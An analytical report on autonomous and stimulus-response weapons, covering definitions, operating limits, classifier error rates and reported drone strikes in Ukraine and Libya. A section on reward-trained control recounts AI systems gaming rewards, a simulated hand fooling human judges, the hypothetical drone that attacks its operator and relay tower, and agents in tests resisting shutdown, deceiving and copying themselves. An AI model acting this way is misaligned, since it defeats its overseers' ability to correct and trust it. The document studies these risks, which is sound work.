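# Will militaries build lethal stimulus-response weapons, and how long would such weapons stay within their limits?

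## What is a lethal stimulus-response system, and what are its bounds?

A lethal stimulus-response system is a weapon that attacks when its sensors detect a set pattern. It has no goals and makes no plans. After a person switches it on or launches it, a rule determines which sensor readings fire its charge or gun. Land and sea mines are the oldest examples. The newest are small drones with a cheap computer and a program trained to recognise vehicles, equipment or people in camera images.

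The open questions are whether armed forces will build and field such weapons, beyond the mines and missile defences they already own, and how long an active weapon will stay within the limits of place, time and target that its operators set. Both answers depend on the definitions used, and governments do not agree on them.

### Reflexes and plans

The rule has three steps: sense, match and act. A naval proximity mine follows it in its simplest form. The mine measures the surrounding magnetic field, which a passing steel hull distorts, and explodes if the distortion exceeds a threshold. An acoustic homing torpedo repeats the steps continually. Its underwater microphones pick up propeller noise, its rudders turn it towards the louder side, and a fuse sets off the charge at the hull. A drone with an image classifier (a program that has learned from labelled pictures to score new ones as "tank",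 "truck" and so on) applies the threshold to the classifier's score. The pattern it matches is far more complex than the mine's and wasn't written by hand, but the three steps are the same.

Let x be the sensor reading, s(x) how well the reading fits the target pattern, and θ the threshold. The weapon attacks when s(x) ≥ θ, its position is inside the permitted area, and the time on its clock is inside the permitted period.

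A drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 seems to have worked this way in its last moments. Outlook India (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that Russian operators directed the drone towards the station and that onboard software then appears to have chosen the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. The evidence is the wreckage, which included an Nvidia computer, and the judgement of Ukrainian officers and specialists. Russia has not publicly confirmed this account.

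Many weapons do somewhat more than react. An air-defence system keeps a track, or running estimate of position and speed, for each approaching missile and predicts where the missile will be when the interceptor arrives. This small model of the world lets the system respond to things its sensors do not register at that instant, though it still fires by rule.

A planning system goes further: it starts from a goal, compares courses of action by their expected results, and chooses the one that serves the goal best. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe "full mission autonomy", in which a system receives a broad goal and works out its own plan of attack. They find that the research is concentrated in air combat, with aircraft such as Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat and the Turkish Kizilelma. At the other end of the range they put "last mile" autonomy, in which people have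 already fixed the parameters and software handles only the final selection or approach.

The difference affects how we judge whether a weapon will stay within its limits. The limits on a reflex are conditions in its rule, so an engineer can check how each one could fail. With a planner, the engineer must also ask what the system would do when a limit keeps it from reaching its goal. No armed force has yet fielded a weapon that plans its own route, finds its target and chooses how to strike it, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper identifies Russia's V2U drone as the closest. But it also credits Russia with fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if "autonomous" has a different meaning in each, since a drone can find and hit a target unaided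 without planning anything.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Diplomats and lawyers argue about autonomous weapons, a category that overlaps with stimulus-response systems but is not identical to them. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". A White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

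The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has nearly the same core definition but adds the mechanism. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes a weapon that a person activates and that then uses force when information from its surroundings matches a "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. Another ICRC statement, *Autonomous weapons*, describes the profile as a generalised approximation of a type of target. This approximation causes much of the trouble, because other things can fit the profile too, and the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when.

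Neither definition requires the weapon to be intelligent, so very old devices can meet both. The ICRC includes mines, ships' close-in guns, the active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at tanks, and some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until a target appears). The American definition would also cover mines, but a separate clause in the Department of Defense directive excludes them. The directive covers missile defences as "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which can fire without the crew but can be overridden by it. It exempts most of them from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, as long as they fire only at equipment and defend bases, vehicles or vessels.

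Homing weapons are harder to classify. The directive has a "semi-autonomous" class for weapons meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A fire-and-forget missile belongs there if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target is within the seeker's reach when the seeker switches on. By that reasoning, a homing torpedo fired at one particular ship is semi-autonomous. The same torpedo, unmodified, is autonomous if its crew fires it down a bearing to home on whichever ship it detects first. The ICRC similarly excludes weapons that merely lock on to a pre-defined target from its definition of autonomous weapons. That also excludes last-stage guidance, the software that steers many current drones onto a target a person has already chosen.

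It is unclear how close together the members of a "specific group" must stay. The directive gives a particular formation of tanks as an example and rules out a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. May the drones now search the area for single tanks? A classifier trained on tanks in general can't tell members of that formation from other tanks nearby, so in practice the target has changed from a specific group to a class, which makes the semi-autonomous weapon autonomous in mid-flight.

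A deeper disagreement is whether to judge a weapon by what it can do or by how its owners use it. The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to do. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, as Just Security notes, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Policy and design settings, both of which can change, keep such a drone semi-autonomous.

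In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that international forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. In September the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United Nations treaty on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury, agreed a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The article also quotes a campaigner's complaint that late changes had substantially diluted the text. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations session on 4 September, the chair said that the working characterisation depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted wording about its purpose or primary function. On the chair's reading, a particular formation picked out by people counts as a specific group, but a weapon still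 falls within the characterisation if people name only a category and the system determines which members to attack.

On that reading, a drone like the Altius would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if an operator approves every shot. The text is not yet binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the member states gave themselves two more years to write an instrument and left undecided whether it would be legally binding.

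Even single verbs have caused disputes. The chair's 2025 draft covered systems that "select and engage" targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair's team later restored "identify" before "select" and added a paragraph to address the worry that this would narrow the category. The worry is reasonable, since a pressure plate hardly identifies anything. CSIS wants to widen the category to include software that assigns targets to other weapons. The ICRC treats tools that only help people decide as a separate subject.

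### The limits and what holds them

Five kinds of limit recur, and each depends on something different.

| Limit | What it restricts | What has to keep working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area | Where the weapon may attack | Its position fix or, for a fixed weapon, the fence around it |
| Duration | When attacks may start and must end | A clock, a battery, or a device that disarms or destroys the weapon |
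| Target profile | Which sensor patterns trigger an attack | The sensors, the threshold or trained model, and surroundings like those the designers assumed |
| Mode of fire | Whether the crew approves each shot, can only veto it, or only switches the weapon on | The setting, and the crew's attention |
| Recall | Whether a person can call off an attack under way | A communications link, and enough time |

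The Department of Defense requires weapons under its directive to complete their engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must stop the engagement or get further input from an operator. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception, and their effects on civilians led states to write special treaties for them.

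Recall is the weakest of the five bounds for a drone. Wood and colleagues describe a form of last-mile autonomy that takes over when the drone loses contact with its operator, and Ukrainian firms sell modules for this purpose. Jamming is a main reason to want this autonomy, but it also cuts the link needed to recall the drone.

### Three ways to fail

A breach is an attack outside a stated limit. Suppose false satellite signals cause a ten-kilometre error in a drone's calculated position, and the drone attacks a truck in a town its operators had excluded. The attack is a breach even if the truck was military.

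An error within the limits is an attack that satisfies every stated limit and still harms something the limits were meant to protect. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, detects radar emissions and dives on their source. It could hit an enemy radar in the area and at the time its operators specified, yet damage a hospital because the radar was on its roof.

Whether a strike counts as a breach depends on how people wrote the limit. If the limit is "tanks only", a weapon that misclassifies a bus as a tank and attacks it has breached the limit. A mine whose only limit is "anything above this weight that crosses this spot" kills the passengers of the same bus without a breach. Loose limits therefore yield few breaches, so a low count is poor evidence of safety unless one knows how strict the limits were.

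The directive does not separate these cases. It uses "unintended engagement" for force against anything the commander did not mean to attack, and for unacceptable collateral damage. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to zero, while still meeting the mission's objectives. This approach may be sensible for an army, but it combines a problem that better engineering might solve (the drone in the wrong town) with one that needs better orders (the radar on the hospital).

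In the last kind of failure, the machine works as designed but people change its limits. An officer extends the permitted hours, adds a class of vehicle to the target list, or turns the switch from "approve each shot" to "automatic". Every later attack may then be within the new limits but far outside those the designers tested. The Department of Defense partly recognises this danger. It requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures come to differ substantially from those the reviewers approved.

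### Three meanings of "how long"

An engineer, an air-defence officer and a treaty negotiator might each use a different measure of how long a weapon will stay within its limits.

Unattended time is how long a weapon can attack while no one can stop it. For a small drone, this is minutes at most. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link five kilometres from the target, no one can stop it for the last three minutes of its flight. These minutes add up across a fleet. CSIS estimates that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, most of them still flown by pilots. If 200,000 drones a month each spent three minutes unattended, the total would be 10,000 hours a month.

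Running time is how long a system operates continuously without a restart or check. An air-defence battery may run for days while its crew works in shifts. Its unattended time is nominally close to zero because someone is always at the console, but small software faults can build up until someone restarts it. An incoming missile may also leave the crew only seconds to object, and they then have less control than the low unattended time suggests.

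Service life is the number of years a type of weapon stays in use, through updates and changes of setting. A sentry gun may stay at a border post for a decade or more. In that time its software changes, new crews arrive with new orders, and farmers may return to fields that were empty when engineers set the target profile. A mine can stay in the ground just as long without any crew or updates. For a mine, all three periods start the day a soldier arms it and end only when somebody clears it, something sets it off, or its parts fail, unless the designers gave it a battery that runs down or a charge that destroys it.

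## How does a learned weapon turn what it senses into an attack?

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a test range in Sweden, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, people drew the map, set the parameters and pressed a button to start the mission, and a pilot stayed in reserve with a live connection, but software on board picked the target and carried out the attack.

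In a weapon like this, the sense-match-act rule of a mine grows into six stages.

### From the map to the dive

The weapon must first reach its search area. It estimates its position from satellite signals or, where an enemy jams them, by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. Vermeer, which supplies such navigation to Ukraine, uses a neural network for the comparison, its chief executive explains in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training.) Often a person still guides the weapon to the area. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to keep doing so before the search begins, because an error during a 200-kilometre solo flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians.

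Once the weapon is over the area, a trained network marks the parts of each image that may contain an object (detection) and gives each part a label and a score (classification). Many programs do both in one pass. Tracking then links the detections from one image to the next, so the software treats them as one moving object. A decision rule then checks whether all the conditions for an attack are met. If they are, final steering keeps the object in view and brings the weapon onto it.

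| Stage | What it produces | Learned or ordinary code | Limit that depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation | An estimate of the weapon's position | Mostly ordinary code; terrain matching may be learned | Area |
| Detection | Parts of the image that may contain an object | Learned | Target profile |
| Classification | A label and a score | Learned | Target profile |
| Tracking | One object followed across many images | Mostly ordinary code | Target profile: the weapon must stay on the object that passed |
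| Decision rule | Attack or no attack | Ordinary code | Threshold, map, clock and mode of fire |
| Final steering | Commands to the motors or fins | Ordinary code, sometimes learned | Recall, if a link still exists |

The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software compares camera images with previously uploaded examples and does not understand the situation as an operator would. He is right about understanding. His description of stored examples fits terrain matching but is imprecise for classification, because a neural network does not keep its training pictures. The weapon carries only the numbers adjusted during training, and it normally does not learn during a flight, so those numbers stay fixed.

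Most of the limits are in the decision rule, a few lines of ordinary code that an engineer can read and test. The rule's inputs are less dependable. The line that forbids attacks outside the map relies on an estimated position, and the line that restricts attacks to tanks relies on the output of a network that nobody can check line by line. The tank restriction is probably the hardest limit to verify, although it looks like the simplest.

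The timing of the code's area check also matters. If the code checks only once, when the weapon locks on, a truck can drive out of the permitted zone during the dive and the weapon will follow it out. Repeating the check until impact would prevent this, provided the weapon can still break off.

Even last-stage guidance involves some selection. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in The Telegraph India's *‘No way without AI’* says the guidance has been trained on cars, motorcycles and so on, and adjusts to a car when the pilot sets a point during the approach. According to Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), people left even the final aim point to the software in the Zaporizhzhia strike.

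### Choosing the threshold

Someone has to choose the score at which the weapon attacks, and no choice eliminates both missed targets and other objects accepted as targets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drones search a district containing 10 tanks and 990 other vehicles. At a strict threshold, 6 tanks pass and 4 are missed, while about one of the other vehicles (0.1%) also passes. If the army lowers the threshold, 9 tanks pass, but so do about 20 other vehicles (2%). About two in three of the objects that pass are then not tanks, even though the classifier still rejects 98% of the other vehicles.

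The result depends on how rare real targets are. Against an armoured column with no other traffic around, the lower threshold would do little harm. A threshold that suits one place can therefore be reckless to use in another, even if the software works equally well in both.

The score is also not a probability. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press pictures of Russian vehicles with a percentage above each, lower for distant vehicles and as high as 90% for some near ones. A score of 90% can be read as "right nine times out of ten" only if someone has compared the scores with the truth, in conditions like those of the attack. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) cites an experiment in which vision software labelled images unrecognisable to people as familiar objects, with more than 99% confidence.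 Networks have improved a great deal since then, but a simple classifier still divides its score among the categories it has, so it labels even an object that belongs to none of them.

### One false alarm in a million images

Small error rates add up. Take an illustrative weapon whose camera delivers 30 images a second, and suppose that in each image the chance of a false alarm (a wrong object that scores above the threshold) is one in a million. If p is that chance, n is the number of images, and the images are independent of each other, then the chance of at least one false alarm is

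1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately 1 − e^(−pn).

In 20 minutes the camera delivers 36,000 images, so pn is 0.036 and the chance is about 3.5%. In 10 hours it delivers 1,080,000 images, so pn is 1.08 and the chance is about 66%. Software that looks tolerable on a short flight therefore looks unusable in a sentry gun that a crew leaves on automatic overnight.

But the images are not independent. Two images taken a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene, and a fixed network normally gives the same output for the same input. Standard tracking software assumes that errors occur at random over time, but *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) attributes most false detections in self-driving cars to stationary features seen from a certain angle. A water tank that resembles a vehicle from the south will resemble one in every image until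 the drone has passed it.

This lowers the average risk. If each false alarm lasts for 30 images, the 1.08 false images expected in 10 hours amount to only 0.036 separate episodes, and the chance of at least one falls from 66% to about 3.5%. But that average covers very different situations. The risk is close to zero if there is no lookalike in the area, but if there is one, the weapon will attack it almost every time it approaches from the angle that triggers the false alarm. Hours are therefore a poor measure of exposure, because the number of new scenes per hour varies so much. A sentry gun facing an empty field encounters few new scenes in a night, while a drone crossing several villages may encounter hundreds in 15 minutes.

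Correlation also weakens the usual remedy, which is to wait until a detection has persisted over several images. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes civil cameras whose fire detector reacts to clouds, steam and grey surfaces, and reports that such checks over time sharply reduce false alarms. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), which deals with driving, counts a false object as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of 15 images, or half a second of video. If errors were independent and one image in a hundred gave a false alarm, the chance of ten or more in a given set of 15 would be about 3 in 100 million billion. In practice, the rule filters out brief false detections but not the water tank, because the detector makes the same mistake in image after image.

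Software that counts every image as independent evidence can also greatly overestimate the chance that an object is a target. Suppose one object in a thousand is a target, and the detector responds to 95% of targets and 5% of everything else (these numbers are invented too). After one detection, the chance that the object is a target is about 2%. After three detections, software that treats them as independent calculates 87%. If the second and third images merely repeat the first, the true figure is still about 2%. A view from another side, or from a different kind of sensor, would provide more evidence than another hundred images from the same sensor at the same angle.

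### Can a weapon without goals try to escape its limits?

Much of the worry about losing control of AI is about systems that resist control. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises the standard argument that a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to resist shutdown, because it can usually achieve more of whatever it aims at by continuing to operate. Philosophers dispute this even for systems with goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that a system may have many goals, some of which outweigh its survival, and that nobody can predict resistance without assuming what those goals are and how much each one counts.

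A stimulus-response weapon doesn't try to preserve itself. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists the conditions under which self-preserving behaviour can emerge: a goal, some information, means, room to operate and enough intelligence. A drone with an image classifier has means and some room, but it has no goal, and its information is about shapes on the ground. A recall order is another input, and the drone is programmed to break off when it receives one. To resist the order, the software would have to compare the results of obeying and disobeying, and none of the six stages makes that comparison. For the same reason, the weapon cannot behave well during tests to deceive its operators later.

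The argument seems right for this kind of weapon, though "no goals" isn't quite the right description of what makes it safe. Boulanin and Verbruggen class the homing function of the Meteor, a European air-to-air missile, as goal-based because its control system works out the quickest and most energy-efficient route to a given target. The missile therefore has a goal in a narrow sense, but nobody expects it to attack its crew, because its choices are about routes and the people who launched it play no part in the calculation. The protection comes from the software having no model of the people who could stop it and no options for influencing them. Designers can gradually weaken that protection by giving a weapon a broader model of its surroundings and more options.

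The argument does not rule out more ordinary failures, none of which requires the weapon to have a goal. The classifier can mistake a bus for a tank. An officer can enter one corner of the map incorrectly, and the weapon will then stay within the wrong area. A hardware fault can corrupt the network's calculations so that it reports objects that are not there, a problem that *Hardware faults that matter* examines.

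*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that people can also lose control of an AI that is "merely unpredictable but not goal-directed". It leaves such cases out on the ground that a system that actively resists correction is much harder to recover from. This difference matters for a sentry gun, since a crew that notices it firing at the wrong things can switch it off and it will stay off. The difference hardly matters for a drone that has lost its link, since a recall order would not reach it anyway.

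Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, went further in an interview on the online forum LessWrong in the early 2010s. He saw no danger in clever AI, only in "stupid AI that is so bad that it kills us by accident", and thought that if AI ever caused human extinction, the most likely reason would be that people had relied on it too much. His dismissal of clever AI now looks wrong. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* describes tests in which AI agents tried to avoid shutdown, used deception or pressure, and in a few cases tried to copy themselves to another machine. But his remark about stupid AI fits learned weapons well, because a limited classifier and too much reliance on it are enough to destroy the bus.

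Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, agree that the dangers of learned weapons do not depend on superhuman AI. They argue that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers die, and that this effect will grow as the weapons improve. Even a capable weapon that never left its limits would contribute to this danger.

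### Control trained by reward

Unlike an image classifier, software that controls movement can learn by reinforcement. It tries out actions, usually in a simulation, a reward function scores the results, and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The finished controller may still be a reflex that converts sensor readings directly into movements. But training has selected it for the effects of those movements, so any behavior that raises the score can become part of the reflex, including behavior the designers never wanted.

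*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems. In one, software learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score. Its boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats and did not finish the race, but it averaged 20% more points than human players. In a combat game, researchers rewarded simulated units for damaging the enemy. The units learned to let the enemy's shields recover so that they could damage the shields again, even when they could have destroyed the enemy outright. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a drone that earns its reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. The book adds that most practical reward functions are open to such exploits to some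 degree.

A correct reward does not guarantee the right behaviour either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an experiment in which software earned points in a video game only for collecting a coin, which normally lay at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the software ignored it and went to the end of the level. Similarly, a weapon whose targets in training always stood beside a road could learn to attack whatever is beside a road.

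Training by reward also turns a limit into a penalty that can be outweighed by other rewards. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulated aircraft lose points if they leave the permitted area. The penalty is so large that an aircraft that eliminates two opponents and then hits the boundary should finish with a negative score. But suppose, for illustration, that a kill earns 1 point and a breach loses 2.5. A manoeuvre that secures a kill with a 20% risk of crossing the boundary then earns 1 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 points on average, so training will favour it. A firmer limit would need ordinary code after the network to block any command that leads out of the area, and that code would again rely on the estimated position.

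A system without goals may also learn to deceive if it is trained by reward. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The software learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding the object. Training reinforced whatever the judges approved, so the software needed no plan to fool them. If officers rated a weapon's training runs from video, the weapon could learn to look obedient in the same way.

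### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a weapon trained by reward describes events that never happened. At a conference in London in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had been trained to favor destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, though a human operator had the final say. Because the operator's refusals kept it from destroying sites, the drone attacked the operator. When its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the refusals.

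The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he "misspoke" about a thought experiment, as Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reports. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) adds that the thought experiment came from outside the military. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible.

The story is therefore not evidence, but its reasoning is worth examining. As in the boat race, the software finds an unintended way to score points, and when it is penalized for killing the operator, it destroys the tower instead. For software to learn this by trial and error, the simulation would need an operator and a tower that the drone can destroy, and the refusals would have to stop once they were gone. Silence would also have to count as permission, because killing the operator would gain the drone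 nothing if it could earn points only after an explicit "yes". The thought experiment is thus partly an argument about the mode of fire, since the drone has a reason to remove an operator who can only veto attacks, but not one whose approval it needs.

A drone with a classifier and a threshold could not carry out the attacks in Hamilton's scenario for the same reasons, because it has no points to lose and the tower isn't on its target list. It might still hit its operator's truck if the truck looked enough like an enemy one.

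A planning system could arrive at the tower by working back from its goal, without any practice. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes an early example, a closed test in California of a system from the American company Scout AI. The test began with a single command phrase. A model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and several drones, and one of the drones destroyed an unarmed truck. Scout AI says its software works within defined rules of engagement, and estimated that the system needed at least another year of development.

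For such a weapon, the absence of goals is not reassuring, and there is little evidence on how it would respond to a recall. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control to a power-seeking AI as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. Most of the warning signs came from artificial tests, and no study showed convincingly that its results would apply in real use.

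## Have such weapons already been used?

Yes, both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine use last-stage guidance every day, on targets that people have chosen. There is much less evidence of learned weapons that pick their own target: one strike on a Ukrainian city after which investigators could read the drone's software, one Ukrainian trial known from a drone maker's account, an old and disputed claim about Libya, and several types of drone that officials or analysts describe as self-targeting.

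### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, about six small fixed-wing drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. The drones gave off no radio signal and their Russian operators had no radio link to them, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on the New York Times investigation of 24 August. One drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit its wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Ukraine's state news agency first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India.

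The drone was a Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft that Russia builds close to the front. The ordinary version has a range of up to 40 kilometres and needs a pilot and a radio link. The new version has only a camera and an onboard computer, which navigates, searches for a target and carries out the final attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). That article, published on 9 July, reports the first confirmed interception of such a drone. The Ukrainian description predates the newspaper's investigation by more than six weeks, although it comes from the same side in the war.

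Investigators had several reasons, some stronger than others, to think that the drones were autonomous. The wrecks had no antennas and the group flew in radio silence, so no pilot was steering by radio. But software didn't necessarily choose the target, because a drone without a radio link can also fly to a fixed point on a map. The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs from $249, and Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. This computer can run an image classifier, but Russia could also have installed it only for terrain matching.

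The best evidence is the drone's software. It was not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that listed the kinds of object the drone was trained to attack.

Some of this evidence is not public. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two drones of this type, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the newspaper's article does not include the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Readers have only Ukrainian officials' word for what was on that drone's computer. The many other news reports repeat the investigation without independently confirming it, and Nvidia confirmed only the hardware.

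That the drone was aiming at propane tanks is also an inference. The code lists what the drone could attack, and the drone hit a wall, so the point of impact does not show what it was aiming at. The general account is still probably right. Ukraine had found similar wrecks before 6 July, some of them almost intact, and the city's defenders have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

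Accounts differ on whether the drone chose its own target. According to Hindustan Times, operators sent it to an area without designating a target. According to Meduza and Tom's Hardware, they sent it to a particular petrol station and left only the final object to the software. If the second account is right, one could argue that people chose the target and the software chose only where to hit it.

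But a pilot who uses last-stage guidance sees the object and marks it, whereas nobody could see the station during this attack. The software would presumably have accepted as a target any object of the right kind that it detected there. It seems fair to call the drone an autonomous weapon with a tight area limit. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting.

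The deaths look like the result of an error within the weapon's limits, not a breach of them. As far as anyone can tell, the software was heading for a permitted kind of object in the area its operators had set. It hit the wall because its final steering failed, not because it mistook the wall for a tank, and a human pilot could have flown into the same building. Calling this a breach because the drone struck something that was not on its target list would make every shell that misses its target a breach too, and the word would stop being useful. The Pentagon's broader term, "unintended engagement", covers the case either way.

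Even calling the strike an "error within the limits" assumes that the limits were meant to protect the residents, which is doubtful. The operators had sent explosives to a petrol station in a city. If the drone had hit the propane tanks, it would have stayed within all its limits and might have killed more people. The strike is therefore poor evidence on whether learned weapons stay within their limits, because the limits allowed an attack that endangered civilians.

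It does show how long a small drone can fly without any way to recall it. A drone with no radio link is unattended for its whole flight. At an assumed 100 kilometres an hour, just the 14 kilometres from the front line would take more than eight minutes.

### The Ukrainian test of 2024

Ukraine may have used self-targeting drones two years earlier, and against people. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a mission near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. According to the summary of the interview in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters to the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered.

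The drones flew three to five kilometres to a designated section of the front line and then began searching and attacking, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *No operator and no communication*. They had no link to an operator and sent back no video. Piloted drones surveyed the area afterwards, and observers concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Kokhanovskyy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

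The instruction makes the area almost the only limit. The software must still have had some target profile, or the drones would have attacked things like bushes, so it presumably recognised people and vehicles. But a profile that broad also fits a wounded soldier, a soldier trying to surrender, or a farmer who had stayed behind. If a drone had killed any of them inside the designated section, it would still have been operating within its limits.

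Even the area limit is hard to check. Ten drones took off, and the reported hits were two soldiers and a truck. Several drones may have struck the same target, or some may have crashed or run out of battery. The published accounts don't cover what happened to the rest, so we can't tell whether they all stayed within the area.

Much of the story is unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement, as Gerald Mako writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, because he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which for now need a person at the last step, and he wants Ukraine to relax its rules. But he was describing something his government's policy forbids,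 at an event its embassy hosted, so it seems less likely that he invented it.

He called the drones deadly to everything they found, but also said that Ukraine never used them more widely. An army short of soldiers would have had good reason to repeat a great success. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown that keeping people involved is militarily better. Secrecy or the official ban could explain the pause equally well.

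The evidence is firmer for later Ukrainian tests against objects. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently left office as Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tried a fully autonomous system on fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Meduza gives the number of flights, and Meduza says there were no reports of deaths.

### The claim about Libya

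Mako writes that the Ukrainian test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. But there may have been an earlier case in Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that drones and autonomous weapons had attacked retreating fighters there the year before, and gave the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM, as an example. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

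The claim stayed disputed because the panel described what the drone could do but gave no evidence of which mode its crew had used. The panel also did not clearly state that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, and its phrase "hunted down and remotely engaged" could equally describe a piloted attack. STM denied that the drone attacks people on its own, and the website Inhumain notes that the panel's report did not settle the matter. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code, but nothing comparable is publicly known from Libya, so the case is weak evidence that a machine chose a human target there.

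### How common last-stage guidance has become

Last-stage guidance is already in use, but it is unclear how far to trust the numbers. Ukrainian units use more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision to strike targets, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*. More than 200 Ukrainian companies make drones with AI, and the ministry wants every drone at the front to have it. *Smart weapons* also states that a human operator makes the final decision on each target. In early 2025 the effort was still small. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* counts 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in the purchases that began in 2024, and Ukraine built nearly two million drones that year.

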